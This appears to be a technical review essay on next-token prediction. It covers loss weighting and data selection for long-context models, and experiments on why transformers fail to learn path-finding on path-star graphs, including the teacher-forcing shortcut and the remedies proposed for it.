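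Nine models from different developers are a small and mixed sample, and average loss can be a better guide in other settings. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories and had a larger model grade their writing. Among 18 snapshots of models trained in the ordinary way, which differed in size, learning rate and training time, average loss correlated with the grades at −0.98. Among 15 snapshots from a family trained mostly to imitate another model's top predictions, the correlation was only −0.22. Average loss therefore ranks models well when they improve on all kinds of tokens together. It fails when loss changes differently on different kinds of tokens, as happens if a model gets better at local prediction but not at using distant text.

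### Weighting the loss

If the few tokens that matter get lost in the average, training can weight them more heavily. This keeps the next-token target, whereas other researchers have proposed adding training targets. Fang and colleagues multiply each token's loss by the ratio of its two probabilities, up to a maximum of 5. In the story about Sarah, the last word's ratio is 8, so its loss is multiplied by 5. A token with the same probability in both cases keeps a weight of 1.

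They tried this on existing models while extending them to texts of 32,000 tokens. Here are the scores after 200 training steps, with ordinary training first and weighted training second:

| Model and training text | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, books, first extension method | 26.9 → 28.2 | 24 → 46 | 42.7 → 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, books, second extension method | 25.4 → 25.8 | 26 → 42 | 35.7 → 36.4 |
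| Llama-2-7B, scientific papers | 23.8 → 25.0 | 14 → 16 | 51.9 → 58.6 |
| Mistral-7B, scientific papers | 28.4 → 31.1 | 12 → 26 | 42.9 → 43.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, scientific papers | 28.2 → 28.9 | 14 → 18 | 52.3 → 62.5 |

Weighting helped in every row. The gain was 22 points on the pure lookup task in the first row, but between 0.4 and 2.7 points on LongBench's real documents. Predicting each token a second time increased computation by about 80%, which other settings reduced to 36%.

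Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, compared several weighting schemes while extending Llama-3 8B's context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. They score each token by the absolute difference between its loss with a short context and its loss with a long one. In *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, for example, the character Melquíades reappears after an absence of 10,000 tokens. The first piece of his name, "Mel", has a loss of 4.84 nats with 8,000 tokens of context and 3.76 with 32,000, so it gets a high weight.

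Their gains were small. The scheme that did best on long texts discarded 80% of tokens. It raised the LongBench score from 44.4 to 46.5 and the RULER score from 89.9 to 90.4, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with short questions, from 63.4 to 60.2. The best scheme overall barely changed the MMLU score and gained 0.7 points on LongBench and 0.5 on RULER.

Weighting can also distort what the model learns. Helm and colleagues note that uniform weights are the right choice with unlimited data, because the true distribution of the text then minimises the loss. Suppose that at some point in a novel a character's name and a pronoun are equally likely to come next. If the name has a weight of 5 and the pronoun a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the name a probability of 5/6 instead of 1/2. All these schemes also need a model that can already judge which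 tokens depend on distant text, so Helm and colleagues consider them unsuitable for the early stages of pre-training. None of these experiments tests whether weighting would help a model trained from scratch.

A different approach uses the next-token signal again when the model reads a prompt. Each prompt token shows what followed the text before it, so the prompt is also training data. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, found that full training on every prompt required too much computation, so they adjust a single set of weights in selected layers. As the model reads, their method stores each selected layer's activity at each position and its input at the next position. It then computes, in one step, the small change to the weights that best predicts the next input from the stored activity. The model answers with the changed weights, and the method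 then restores the originals.

This raised RULER scores by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models, averaged over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On LongBench-v2, a harder set of questions about real documents, one model gained 5.6 points and another gained 3.7. The models had extra pre-training to prepare them for these updates, but that can't explain the gain by itself, because a competing method with the same data and computing budget didn't improve on the original models' RULER scores. The next-token signal in a long document evidently contains useful information that the models didn't use when they only read it.

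### Is the shortage in the data?

Defenders of next-token prediction can reply that it rewards learning long-range dependencies wherever they occur, but that most training text contains few of them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Long Context is Not Long at All*. Many long training samples are unrelated short documents joined end to end, and even in a novel most tokens depend on a short stretch of preceding text. Reweighting the loss cannot teach a model dependencies that its training text lacks.

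One method scores documents by how much their earlier parts help to predict distant later parts. It cuts each document into 256 segments of 128 tokens and uses a small model to measure a segment's perplexity with and without an earlier segment in context. If the perplexity falls from 20 to 15, the dependency strength is 5/20, or 0.25. The final score also gives more weight to dependencies between distant segments and penalises repetitive documents.

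Next they trained Llama-2 models with ordinary next-token prediction on the full set of books and code, a random half, or the top-scoring half. On a test of retrieving one item from 300 key-value pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 59.5 with the full set, 52.6 with the random half and 86.0 with the top-scoring half. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 84.1 with either the full set or the top-scoring half. On most tests with real documents, the three training sets gave scores within two or three points of each other.

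Helm and colleagues studied token weighting, but their results also support this reply, because the choice of training text mattered far more than the weighting. The extended Llama-3 model scored 77.9 on RULER before any further training and 89.9 after ordinary unweighted training on continuous books. That gain was more than 20 times what the best weighting scheme added on top of it. Training on long sequences assembled from separate documents gave a LongBench score of 37.4, compared with 44.4 for training on the books.

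*Which Long Documents Matter?* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods by extending the context of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to 128,000 tokens, using 6 billion training tokens for each method. At the longest test length, randomly chosen long documents beat assembled sequences by about 3.3 points on RULER and 2.5 on HELMET, another set of long-context tests. The best method kept only documents in which more than 5% of the tokens were key tokens, as Fang and colleagues define them. Across three training runs, it beat the random long documents by an average of 3.3 points on RULER and 4.5 on HELMET. Selecting documents by their perplexity, their compressibility, or another model's ratings did no better than random selection.

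The developers of the open model OLMo 3 had earlier found no clear advantage in selecting documents by key tokens rather than by compressibility. Jia and colleagues reproduced that result when they kept the middle 60% of documents on each measure, which discards the documents with the most key tokens. *LongAttn* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead selects documents by how strongly a model's attention links distant passages. *LADM* (2025) also uses attention and reports better results on a range of long-context tasks, though only up to 32,000 tokens.

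Training on the selected documents mainly improves retrieval. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, selection raised the score for recalling facts in 128,000-token texts from 62.8 to 83.5. Scores for answering questions about long documents changed by at most 1.1 points on HELMET, and there was no consistent gain at counting items or tracking variables through a text. One reason may be that the method counts a token as key only if it becomes much more likely once the model is given the distant text. Names and numbers that appeared earlier pass this test easily, but a sentence that keeps a story consistent can often be worded in many ways, so none of its tokens may stand out.

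## Why can seeing the correct answer so far stop a model from learning to plan?

Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that seeing the correct answer so far can let a model predict the later parts without a plan, while the part that does need a plan may be too hard to learn by itself. This differs from the dilution argument, in which the signal for a long-range dependency is too weak for the model to learn it quickly. In their example the signal is strong, but it doesn't indicate how the model could improve.

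### The path-star task

Their test problem uses a path-star graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) in which several separate paths lead out from one centre. The model receives the list of connections (edges), the centre, and the end point of one path. It has to write out the path between the two. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, gives a small example with three paths:

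```
      8 →  2 → 7   (goal)
    ↗
  4 → 9 →  1 → 3
    ↘
      5 → 10 → 6
```

The model doesn't get this drawing. It gets the nine edges in a random order such as this one, each with the node nearer the centre first:

5–10, 4–9, 2–7, 10–6, 4–8, 1–3, 4–5, 8–2, 9–1

After the edges come the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

The model can find the right path by following all three out from 4 and keeping the one that ends at 7, but it is quicker to work backwards from 7. Only one edge ends in 7, and it comes from 2. Only one edge ends in 2, and it comes from 8, which is next to the start. The model then only has to reverse the path it found.

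Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in view:

| Token to predict | Answer visible so far | Edges that fit | What the prediction takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | nothing | none needed | Copy the start from the question |
| 8 | 4 | 4–8, 4–5, 4–9 | Trace the path back from 7 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | 8–2 | Look up one edge |
| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | 2–7 | Look up one edge |

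Only the step from 4 to 8 needs a plan. For every later token, the model can find the edge that begins with the last revealed node and copy the node at its other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping its hoof but was reacting to its coach's involuntary cues.

Most shortcuts that researchers have found in language models link the question to the answer and fail when the questions change, for example when the numbers to multiply get longer. The Clever Hans cheat instead links one part of the answer to the next. It exists only because teacher forcing shows the model the correct answer so far, and it can make the model fail even on the same kind of questions it trained on.

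### How the shortcut removes the help

A model that has learned only the shortcut has to guess the first step. If d paths leave the centre and the model gives each one probability 1/d, its loss on that token is

−ln(1/d) = ln d

For d = 5 this is 1.61 nats, and the other tokens add almost no loss. Averaged over an answer of five tokens, the loss is 0.32 nats, more than a hundred times the reduction in loss from tracking one fact in the earlier example of a 1,000-token document. The gradient on the first step is therefore large, so something else must explain the failure.

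Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation begins with the later tokens, which a transformer quickly learns to predict by simple lookup. It uses an attention pattern called an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and repeats what followed it. Once the model gives 2 a probability of 0.999 after "4, 8", the gradient from that token has fallen to about a thousandth of its maximum. If the model couldn't see 8, learning to predict 2 could teach it to look for the node before 7, which is the first half of the calculation that leads to 8. Because the model can see 8, it never needs to make that calculation.

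This leaves the first step, which the model has to learn from the question alone. Getting from 7 to 8 takes two lookups in a row. A model that gets the first lookup right and the second wrong ends up at an unrelated node, and its prediction is no better than before. Gradient descent follows small improvements, and a half-correct method doesn't produce any here.

Bachmann and Nagarajan express the difficulty as a bound on search time. Suppose that the solution chains l operations and that the model has a set C of candidate operations for each of them. If a single wrong operation spoils the first token completely, the learner has to search through the combinations, which takes time at least proportional to

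|C|^l

In their illustration, each candidate operation finds a node in the edge list and returns the token a certain number of places before it, and only one distance is correct. Tracing a five-node path back from the goal to the first step takes three lookups, so with ten candidates there are 1,000 possible combinations. A 20-node path takes 18 lookups, so there are 10^18.

They offer this as an informal argument and list several conditions under which it fails. The search is manageable if the path is short, if the model has already learned the same task with its steps written out, or if the model tends to use the same operation at every step. The last exception matters a lot here because tracing a path back repeats one lookup, so a network that reused a single operation would have ten options to try instead of 10^18. The bound also can't explain failures on five-node paths, which have only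 1,000 combinations. The case for an unlearnable first step therefore depends mainly on experiments.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found a setting in which networks do learn the first step when trained on it alone. The networks memorised the edges of one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes, so the graph was stored in their weights and did not appear in the question. Trained on only the first token of some paths, they predicted the first token of other paths with up to 100% accuracy. They had come to represent nodes on the same path by similar vectors, so they could find the first step with one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. The bound therefore depends on which operations the network can use, and memorising the graph gave it an easier one.

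### What the networks learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on the original task, in which every question contains a new graph. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that started from random weights. GPT-2 Large is a 36-layer transformer already pre-trained on text. Mamba reads its input in order and keeps a running summary instead of using attention. They trained each network on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. Node labels were drawn at random from 100 numbers, which gives about 7 × 10^17 ways to label even the smallest graph, so a network can't succeed by recognising graphs it has seen.

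The table shows how often each network wrote the whole path correctly. The number of nodes includes the centre.

| Paths | Nodes per path | Chance of guessing right | Cost of guessing, in nats | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 0.69 | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 0.69 | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 1.61 | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
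| 10 | 5 | 10% | 2.30 | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.00 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

On graphs with up to ten paths, every result is within two percentage points of random guessing. The results for graphs with 20 paths are less informative, because the networks had trouble fitting even the training examples.

On the smaller graphs the networks fitted their training examples perfectly, which means they had memorised the first steps. Memorising doesn't help on new graphs, and it can lead to a higher loss than guessing uniformly. If a network picks one of five branches at random, gives it a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly, its expected loss on a new graph is 2.97 nats, compared with 1.61 for a uniform guess. Some networks suddenly generalise long after they have fitted their training data, so Bachmann and Nagarajan kept training the less compute-intensive models for up to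 500 passes through the data, but accuracy stayed at chance.

On the smallest graph, a network could also find the right first step by memorising where it appears in the list for each order of the edges. The eight edges have only 40,320 possible orders, and 200,000 random graphs include nearly all of them. Bachmann and Nagarajan name this kind of memorising as another exception to their argument, but the networks didn't learn it.

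To check that the networks were using the shortcut, the experimenters supplied a random first step and let each network continue. In the example above, the answer might start with "4, 9" when the goal is 7. A network that only looks up edges will continue with 1 and 3 and finish in the wrong place. On every shape except the graphs with 20 paths, the networks followed whichever path they began on to its end in 95.9% to 100% of cases. This shows that the networks produced the later tokens by lookup. It doesn't by itself show that a network can't plan, because training never included a wrong first step.

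Error accumulation plays almost no part in this failure. When GPT-Mini received the correct first step, it completed the path with hardly any mistakes, even on paths of 40 nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no outer procedure that checks and backtracks can make up for a model's failure to learn to plan. That is too strong for this puzzle, because a program that checks whether the path ends at the goal and rules out failed branches needs at most d attempts. The claim is more convincing for tasks with many unplanned choices that can be tested only once the answer is complete. Ten such choices with five options each give almost 10 million combinations.

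To test whether the shortcut interferes with learning the first step, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on that step alone, with the rest of the answer removed. It scored 50.2% with two paths, 18.9% with five and 10.4% with ten, which is chance again. The model therefore fails to learn the first step even without the shortcut, and the shortcut does its damage by removing the help that the later tokens could have given.

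Frydenlund reproduced these results independently with a smaller transformer, using 2 million graphs and a new edge order in every pass through the data. For each number of paths from two to five, none of 11 training runs learned the task, whether the target was the whole path or only the first step. Frydenlund points out that the question then becomes why a network can't work out the first step when the goal is in the prompt. By changing how the prompt presents the graph, Frydenlund found versions of the task that next-token training does solve. The amount of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training on the original 200,000 fixed graphs as more challenging than training on new graphs in every batch, as later studies do.

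### Hiding the answer, or reversing it

Bachmann and Nagarajan then tested whether the networks would learn the task if training removed the shortcut or used a more helpful order.

Teacherless training keeps the targets the same but replaces every revealed answer token in the network's input with a meaningless dummy token. The method comes from *PaSS* (2023), which introduced it to generate text faster. The network now has to predict 8, 2 and 7 from the question alone. It also answers new questions this way, without reading its own earlier output.

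With no revealed node to look up, the easiest tokens are the ones nearest the goal. The network can copy 7 from the question, and one lookup from 7 gives 2. Once it can compute 2, one more lookup gives 8. Each target therefore teaches one step of the backward solution, and the shortcut had removed this help. Consistent with this, when GPT-2 Large trained on graphs with five paths, its accuracy rose earlier on the later tokens than on the first step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw the same order when they repeated the experiment. To produce the first step, such a network must already have computed the whole path and stored it internally.

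The other change keeps teacher forcing but reverses the answer, so the target becomes 7, 2, 8, 4. Every node except the centre has exactly one edge leading into it, so the model can still find each token from the one before it with a single lookup, and in this order that lookup is the correct solution.

The table shows the accuracy of both methods, in percent:

| Paths × nodes | Hidden: GPT-Mini | Hidden: GPT-2 Large | Hidden: Mamba | Reversed: GPT-Mini | Reversed: GPT-2 Large | Reversed: Mamba |
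|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| 2 × 10 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 2 × 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| 10 × 5 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Reversal worked in 13 of 15 cases, which shows that the networks can learn the backward lookups by gradient descent from the same number of examples. The trouble arises when the answer has to be written in the opposite order from the one in which it is easiest to work out. This result doesn't count against next-token prediction in general, since the objective is unchanged.

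Teacherless training is the closer test of the argument, because it keeps the original order and removes only the revealed answer. It succeeded in 5 of 18 cases, four of them with the large pre-trained model. In most of the other cases, the task became so hard that the networks couldn't fit even the training graphs. The experiment shows that revealing the answer can prevent a capable network from learning to plan, but hiding it is not a reliable remedy.

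Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested both methods on three-digit addition. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than the ordinary method but slightly more than training on reversed digits. The shortcut is harder to identify here, but it may be that the first digits of a sum carry information about the rest. For instance, when two single digits add up to a two-digit number starting with 1, the second digit is 0 in 9 of the 45 possible cases and never 9.

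### From graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan rely on the same mechanism when they conjecture that models trained on novels would learn to contrive resolutions for arbitrary conflicts. In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob suddenly turns on Alex but fails to stop him, and Alex defeats Bob, believing him to be evil. As he dies, Bob reveals that he was a double agent, that the king had ordered him to attack, and that he failed on purpose. He tells Alex the king's secrets, and Alex uses them to win.

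The writer must have had the double agent in mind before writing the betrayal. A model in training reads the betrayal and the confession first, so it can predict the resolution from them. It then doesn't learn from the resolution how the betrayal had to be prepared, and would learn the betrayal as an arbitrary event. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this speculation and have not tested it. They add that they haven't shown the failure in very large models and that it may not carry over to everyday text generation.

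The effect is probably weaker in stories. In a path-star graph, each revealed node determines the next one, so the loss on later tokens falls almost to zero and the model stops learning from them. In a story, a confession can lead to many different endings, so the loss on the ending stays well above zero, and the model can still lower it by learning how the earlier events relate to each other. In an online *FAQ* about the paper, Nagarajan concedes that the "striking failure" needs paths that don't branch, and that language does branch, but argues that shortcuts could still waste data and computation without preventing learning altogether.

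*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* replaced the star with a binary tree, in which the revealed nodes no longer give away the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction then began to learn to plan, although models trained to predict several tokens at once still did better. The *FAQ* also predicts that ordinary training would succeed if the data mixed paths of different lengths, because the model could learn the first lookups from short paths and build on them with longer ones.

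Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, looked for this milder effect in puzzles that stand in for creative writing. One is modelled on the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever makes up the joke has to choose the punchline first, even though it comes last. In the puzzle, each "parent" node has several "children", and the model must write two children followed by the parent they share. During training it can predict the parent by finding the node linked to both of the children already shown, so there is little pressure to choose the parent in advance. It then has to learn directly which children go together. With 100 parents and 10 children each, that means learning roughly 10,000 pairs instead of 1,000 parent–child links.

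In another puzzle, the model writes a shuffled list of edges that must form a single closed loop. The paper compares the hidden order of the edges to the way a plot resolves. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. A pre-trained model with 2 billion parameters did better on all four puzzles when trained on both the next-token and teacherless objectives, and its score rose nearly fivefold on the two puzzles about finding connections. Models trained only on the next-token objective also learned these tasks, but less well, and much smaller models gained little or nothing from the teacherless objective. In Nagarajan and colleagues' tests on summarising news articles, the larger models trained with the teacherless objective produced slightly more varied summaries of the same quality, though the difference wasn't always noticeable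 on one of the two datasets.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 2,000 stories and labelled each of 23,355 events by whether it changed a character, a relationship or the outside world. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the types of upcoming events from the models' internal vectors. These classifiers beat a baseline built on overall frequencies for at least four events ahead, but they beat classifiers that used only the text so far for just the next event. If the models had settled their plots well in advance, one might expect the advantage over the text-only classifiers to last longer. But a plan for one particular twist needn't show up in such broad categories, and the study doesn't compare models trained in different ways, so it is only indirect evidence about the training objective.

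*Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures narrative tension in finished stories by how hard it is for a language model to foresee the ending, and finds that stories by leading models have less tension than any other collection it examined. This matches the prediction that models trained on the next token would write uninteresting stories, but not the prediction that their twists would be arbitrary, since arbitrary twists should make endings hard to foresee.

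## Does the path-finding failure come from the objective or from the task?

Much of the path-finding failure comes from the task. Networks learn to find paths on small graphs by ordinary next-token prediction after small changes to the training data. The objective still matters, because adding a loss on later tokens worked better than any of those changes. Every method became less reliable as the graphs in the prompt grew.

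Treating the failure as evidence about language models involves three separate claims: that the next-token loss has its minimum at the right answer, that gradient descent reaches that minimum, and that ordinary text resembles the test. Nobody disputes the first, since a network that always finds the first step has a lower loss than one that guesses it. Frydenlund (2024) also proved that a transformer can represent the solution using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with path length. Cao and Vempala's theorem is also about the minimum, so it doesn't apply to a network that gets stuck far above it. The path-finding experiments mostly test whether gradient descent reaches the minimum.

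### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on path-star graphs with 2 to 5 paths. Each network saw 100 million examples, generated during training so that memorising a fixed set of graphs couldn't help. Frydenlund used only as many node labels as nodes, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan had drawn labels from 100 numbers. Each graph shape got five runs with different random seeds, and a run succeeded if the network wrote more than 95% of test paths correctly. Without further changes, no run succeeded on any of eight shapes, the smallest of which had nine nodes.

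Frydenlund then changed the question in several ways. One version listed each path's edges from the centre outward, still mixed in with the edges of other paths. Without this ordering, the network needs one rule for joining 8–2 to 2–7 when 8–2 comes first and another when it comes second, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In other versions, the goal during training could be any node on the path, paths of different lengths were mixed, or the network trained mainly on graphs with branching paths and was tested on path-stars.

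Other methods change how the network trains on the answer. Hiding random answer tokens from the network's input disables the shortcut wherever the previous node is hidden. The ranking method keeps the next-token loss and adds a second loss that trains the network to rank the remaining nodes in path order, all above the nodes on other paths.

The table shows the percentage of successful runs, averaged over graphs with 2 to 5 paths:

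| Change | 5 nodes per path | 7 nodes per path | 9 nodes per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Edges listed from the centre outward | 90 | 40 | 20 (2 and 3 paths only) |
| Random answer tokens hidden | 85 | 45 | 10 |
| Any node on the path as the goal | 80 | 60 | not tested |
| Mixed path lengths, up to the number shown | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| Branching graphs in training | 100 | 60 | 20 |
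| Ranking of future tokens | 95 | 85 | 90 |

Every row except the last uses next-token prediction as the only objective. The decline is steep given that a graph with five paths of seven nodes has only 31 nodes. Some of the decline may be due to limited training. In every run with branching graphs and seven-node paths, the network finished well above chance, and Frydenlund expects that such runs would have succeeded with more training.

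The rows are not equally strong evidence against Bachmann and Nagarajan. Hiding random answer tokens is a milder form of their own teacherless training, so its success supports their view that revealing the answer does harm. Mixed lengths and varied goals are stronger evidence against them, because the networks learn the task even though both leave the revealed answer and the shortcut in place. Nagarajan had predicted in the *FAQ* that mixed lengths would work, so both sides accept that the right data can make up for the shortcut. They disagree about how far the original failure generalizes to other tasks.

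### Why the minimal task is hard

Frydenlund attributes the failure to the lack of easier problems in the original task. In the previous section's graph, the path from 4 to 7 runs 4, 8, 2, 7. If the goal is 8, the first step is a copy of the goal. If the goal is 2, finding the first step takes one lookup, and if it is 7, two. A network trained on all three goals can learn to copy, then to do one lookup, then two. In the original task, every goal is at the full distance. The later answer tokens could have served as easier problems, but the shortcut makes them useless for this. Frydenlund calls this "supervision adulteration", meaning that extra information in the training signal spoils the part from which the network would have learned the skill.

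This explains why changes as different as hiding tokens and mixing lengths both work. It also fits a failure on a looser version of the branching-graph task, in which several branches could correctly come next, so the training target spread its probability over them. Few runs succeeded. Frydenlund suspects that training on this target leads the network to divide its probability evenly among the branches, as networks that fail the original task do.

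Another experiment suggests that the networks struggle with following a chain of edges internally, without writing down the steps, rather than with choosing between paths. Before answering, the network had to write out the first node and the end node of every path. For the example graph, sorted by first node, the list would be 5 6, 8 7, 9 3. Making this list requires no choice between paths, because only one route leads outward from each first node. The networks learned to list the first nodes, which are all next to the centre, but only 4 of 80 runs learned to match them with the right end nodes. In the other runs, the networks could only guess. Difficulty following chains is a narrower failing than an inability to plan, but planning often requires such chains.

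The original settings also made the task harder in ways unrelated to planning. An earlier team reported that naming any node on the path as the goal didn't help. When Frydenlund repeated the test with 100 labels, a fixed set of training graphs and the question after the edges, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 in the new settings. Researchers can't tune training settings on a task where every run scores at chance, so Frydenlund chose them using the version with ordered edges.

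It remains unclear why networks need the easier problems. One clue comes from parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so a method that ignores even one digit does no better than guessing. Other researchers have shown how to write parity as a path-star problem in which the network outputs only the first step, so that step is at least as hard to learn as parity. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point to recent proofs that parity is hard to learn by gradient descent, and these proofs carry over to chains of lookups in a prompt. Frydenlund tested the idea that the first step is hard because it depends on a single token, the goal. Naming several nodes of the path in the question helped on the smallest graphs, but naming one randomly chosen node worked better, so the experiment gives the idea little support.

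### Larger graphs

The same mixture of success and failure appears in an experiment with no such shortcut. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict only the next node on a path between a start and a goal in a given graph, so teacher forcing could not reveal any later part of the answer. Unlike ordinary language models, their main networks could draw on later positions as well as earlier ones.

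Success depended on which graphs the networks trained on. Saparov and colleagues measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a network must search from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In graphs with randomly drawn edges, the lookahead is usually one or two, and more than six is extremely unlikely. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five. Another network trained on "balanced" graphs, in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common, and extra chains and connections prevented the network from finding the answer by counting a node's edges. This network was nearly perfect on all three kinds of test graph, including path-stars. A network trained on lookaheads only up to 12 handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

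Saparov and colleagues attribute the success of the balanced graphs to removing shortcuts, while Frydenlund attributes it to mixing easy and hard problems. The balanced graphs do both, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. Frydenlund's results with mixed lengths suggest that mixing can be enough, at least on very small graphs.

Saparov and colleagues disturbed individual attention weights and observed the effect to work out what the successful networks had learned. For each node, the network stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. In principle, the distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers are more than enough for a lookahead of 20.

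But the chance of learning this method fell as the graphs grew. With eight layers and 14 random seeds for each size, the share of networks that learned even the training examples fell almost to zero. Larger networks didn't help. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they reached a mediocre solution sooner, but the amount of training needed to find the right one had no clear relation to network size. Networks in which tokens can't attend to later ones, as in ordinary language models, had the same trouble. So at least part of the difficulty comes from training transformers on this kind of problem and not from revealing the answer. Saparov and colleagues didn't test other objectives, and they acknowledge that much larger networks, or training on easy examples before hard ones, might change the result.

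Harder training examples can even make the model learn the wrong method. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether two nodes are connected at all. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this task on graphs whose diameter, the largest number of steps needed to get between any two connected nodes, is at most 3^L (9 steps for two layers, 27 for three). When most training graphs are within this limit, training leads to the correct method. Graphs beyond it push the network toward a rule of thumb based on how many edges each node has. In their experiments, keeping the training graphs within the limit led both simplified and standard transformers to learn the correct method.

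Search is also easier to learn when the network writes it out. Depth-first search moves to an unvisited neighbour when there is one and otherwise backs up, so no single move requires looking far ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer learns this procedure from suitably chosen examples and then applies it to new graphs. The proof assumes an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In Saparov and colleagues' experiments, three-layer networks learned to continue such a search at every graph size tested, but had more difficulty as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

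### When the graph is in the weights

As the previous section described, the failure on the first step disappears when a network memorises the graph instead of reading it in the prompt, even if that step is the only part of the path it trains on. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of example. In one, the input was a node and the target was its neighbour, and these examples taught the network every edge in both directions. In the other, the input was the end of a path and the target was the path from the centre to that node. They held back a quarter of the paths for testing, and the networks found held-back paths of up to ten steps.

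One possible explanation is that the shortcut is slower to learn when the edges are in the weights, which would give the network time to learn the backward solution from the later tokens. If so, the network should learn the tokens nearest the goal first, as it does in teacherless training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that it learned the tokens in no particular order, so it doesn't seem to learn the first step from the later tokens.

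Instead, they explain the result by how the network stores the edges. Researchers usually picture a lookup table. Each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), and a separate matrix W records which nodes are neighbours:

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The score is high only for direct neighbours, so finding the start of a ten-step path takes a long chain of lookups. The networks had stored the edges more as positions on a map, which in its simplest form is

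score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Here the vectors contain the structure of the graph. Nodes on the same path end up close together even if they never appeared in the same example, so a single comparison can find the first step. When the experimenters froze the vectors so that this structure could not form, the networks failed.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues find this puzzling because they can't identify anything in training that favours a map over a table. The map also formed in networks trained only on single edges, so the path-finding examples aren't responsible. The networks had enough room for a table, since one layer of the width they used can store roughly 147,000 associations and their largest graph has about 50,000 edges. The table is also easier to learn. On a tiny graph, it formed within two steps of gradient descent, whereas the map took about 100. The map isn't much more compact either,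 since the table takes at most about twice the space for graphs like these.

There is a partial answer for a much simpler network, which has only one vector per node and can't store an ordinary table. Its vectors line up with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph's edges, and these eigenvectors describe large-scale structure, such as which nodes lie on the same path. This happened even when each vector had far more numbers than the graph had nodes, so lack of space didn't force it. The map in a full transformer looks similar but less tidy, and why the transformer learns it instead of the table is an open question.

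The result shows that next-token training can succeed on a long chain of steps without any intermediate help, but not that a network can do the same with facts it has just read, as the original task requires. The advantage also doesn't extend to every memorised graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also supplies a graph's connections as separate training examples, and finds that transformers learn connectivity for only some graphs.

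### Does ordinary text resemble the test?

Frydenlund calls the original claim about next-token prediction, and the conjecture that the failure extends to tasks such as writing stories, "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". If a slight change in the data makes the task learnable, the failure should be less severe on richer tasks, which offer many easier problems along the way. Words are also related by meaning, whereas the node labels are arbitrary. Frydenlund therefore argues that the path-star task is unsuitable for judging new training methods, although papers such as *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* use it for that purpose.

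This argument is plausible, but Frydenlund didn't test it on ordinary text, and one of Bachmann and Nagarajan's results is evidence against it. GPT-2 Large had already trained on a large amount of varied text, yet it still scored at chance on path-star graphs. Either it hadn't learned the chain of lookups that the task requires, or it couldn't apply what it had learned to a list of numbers.

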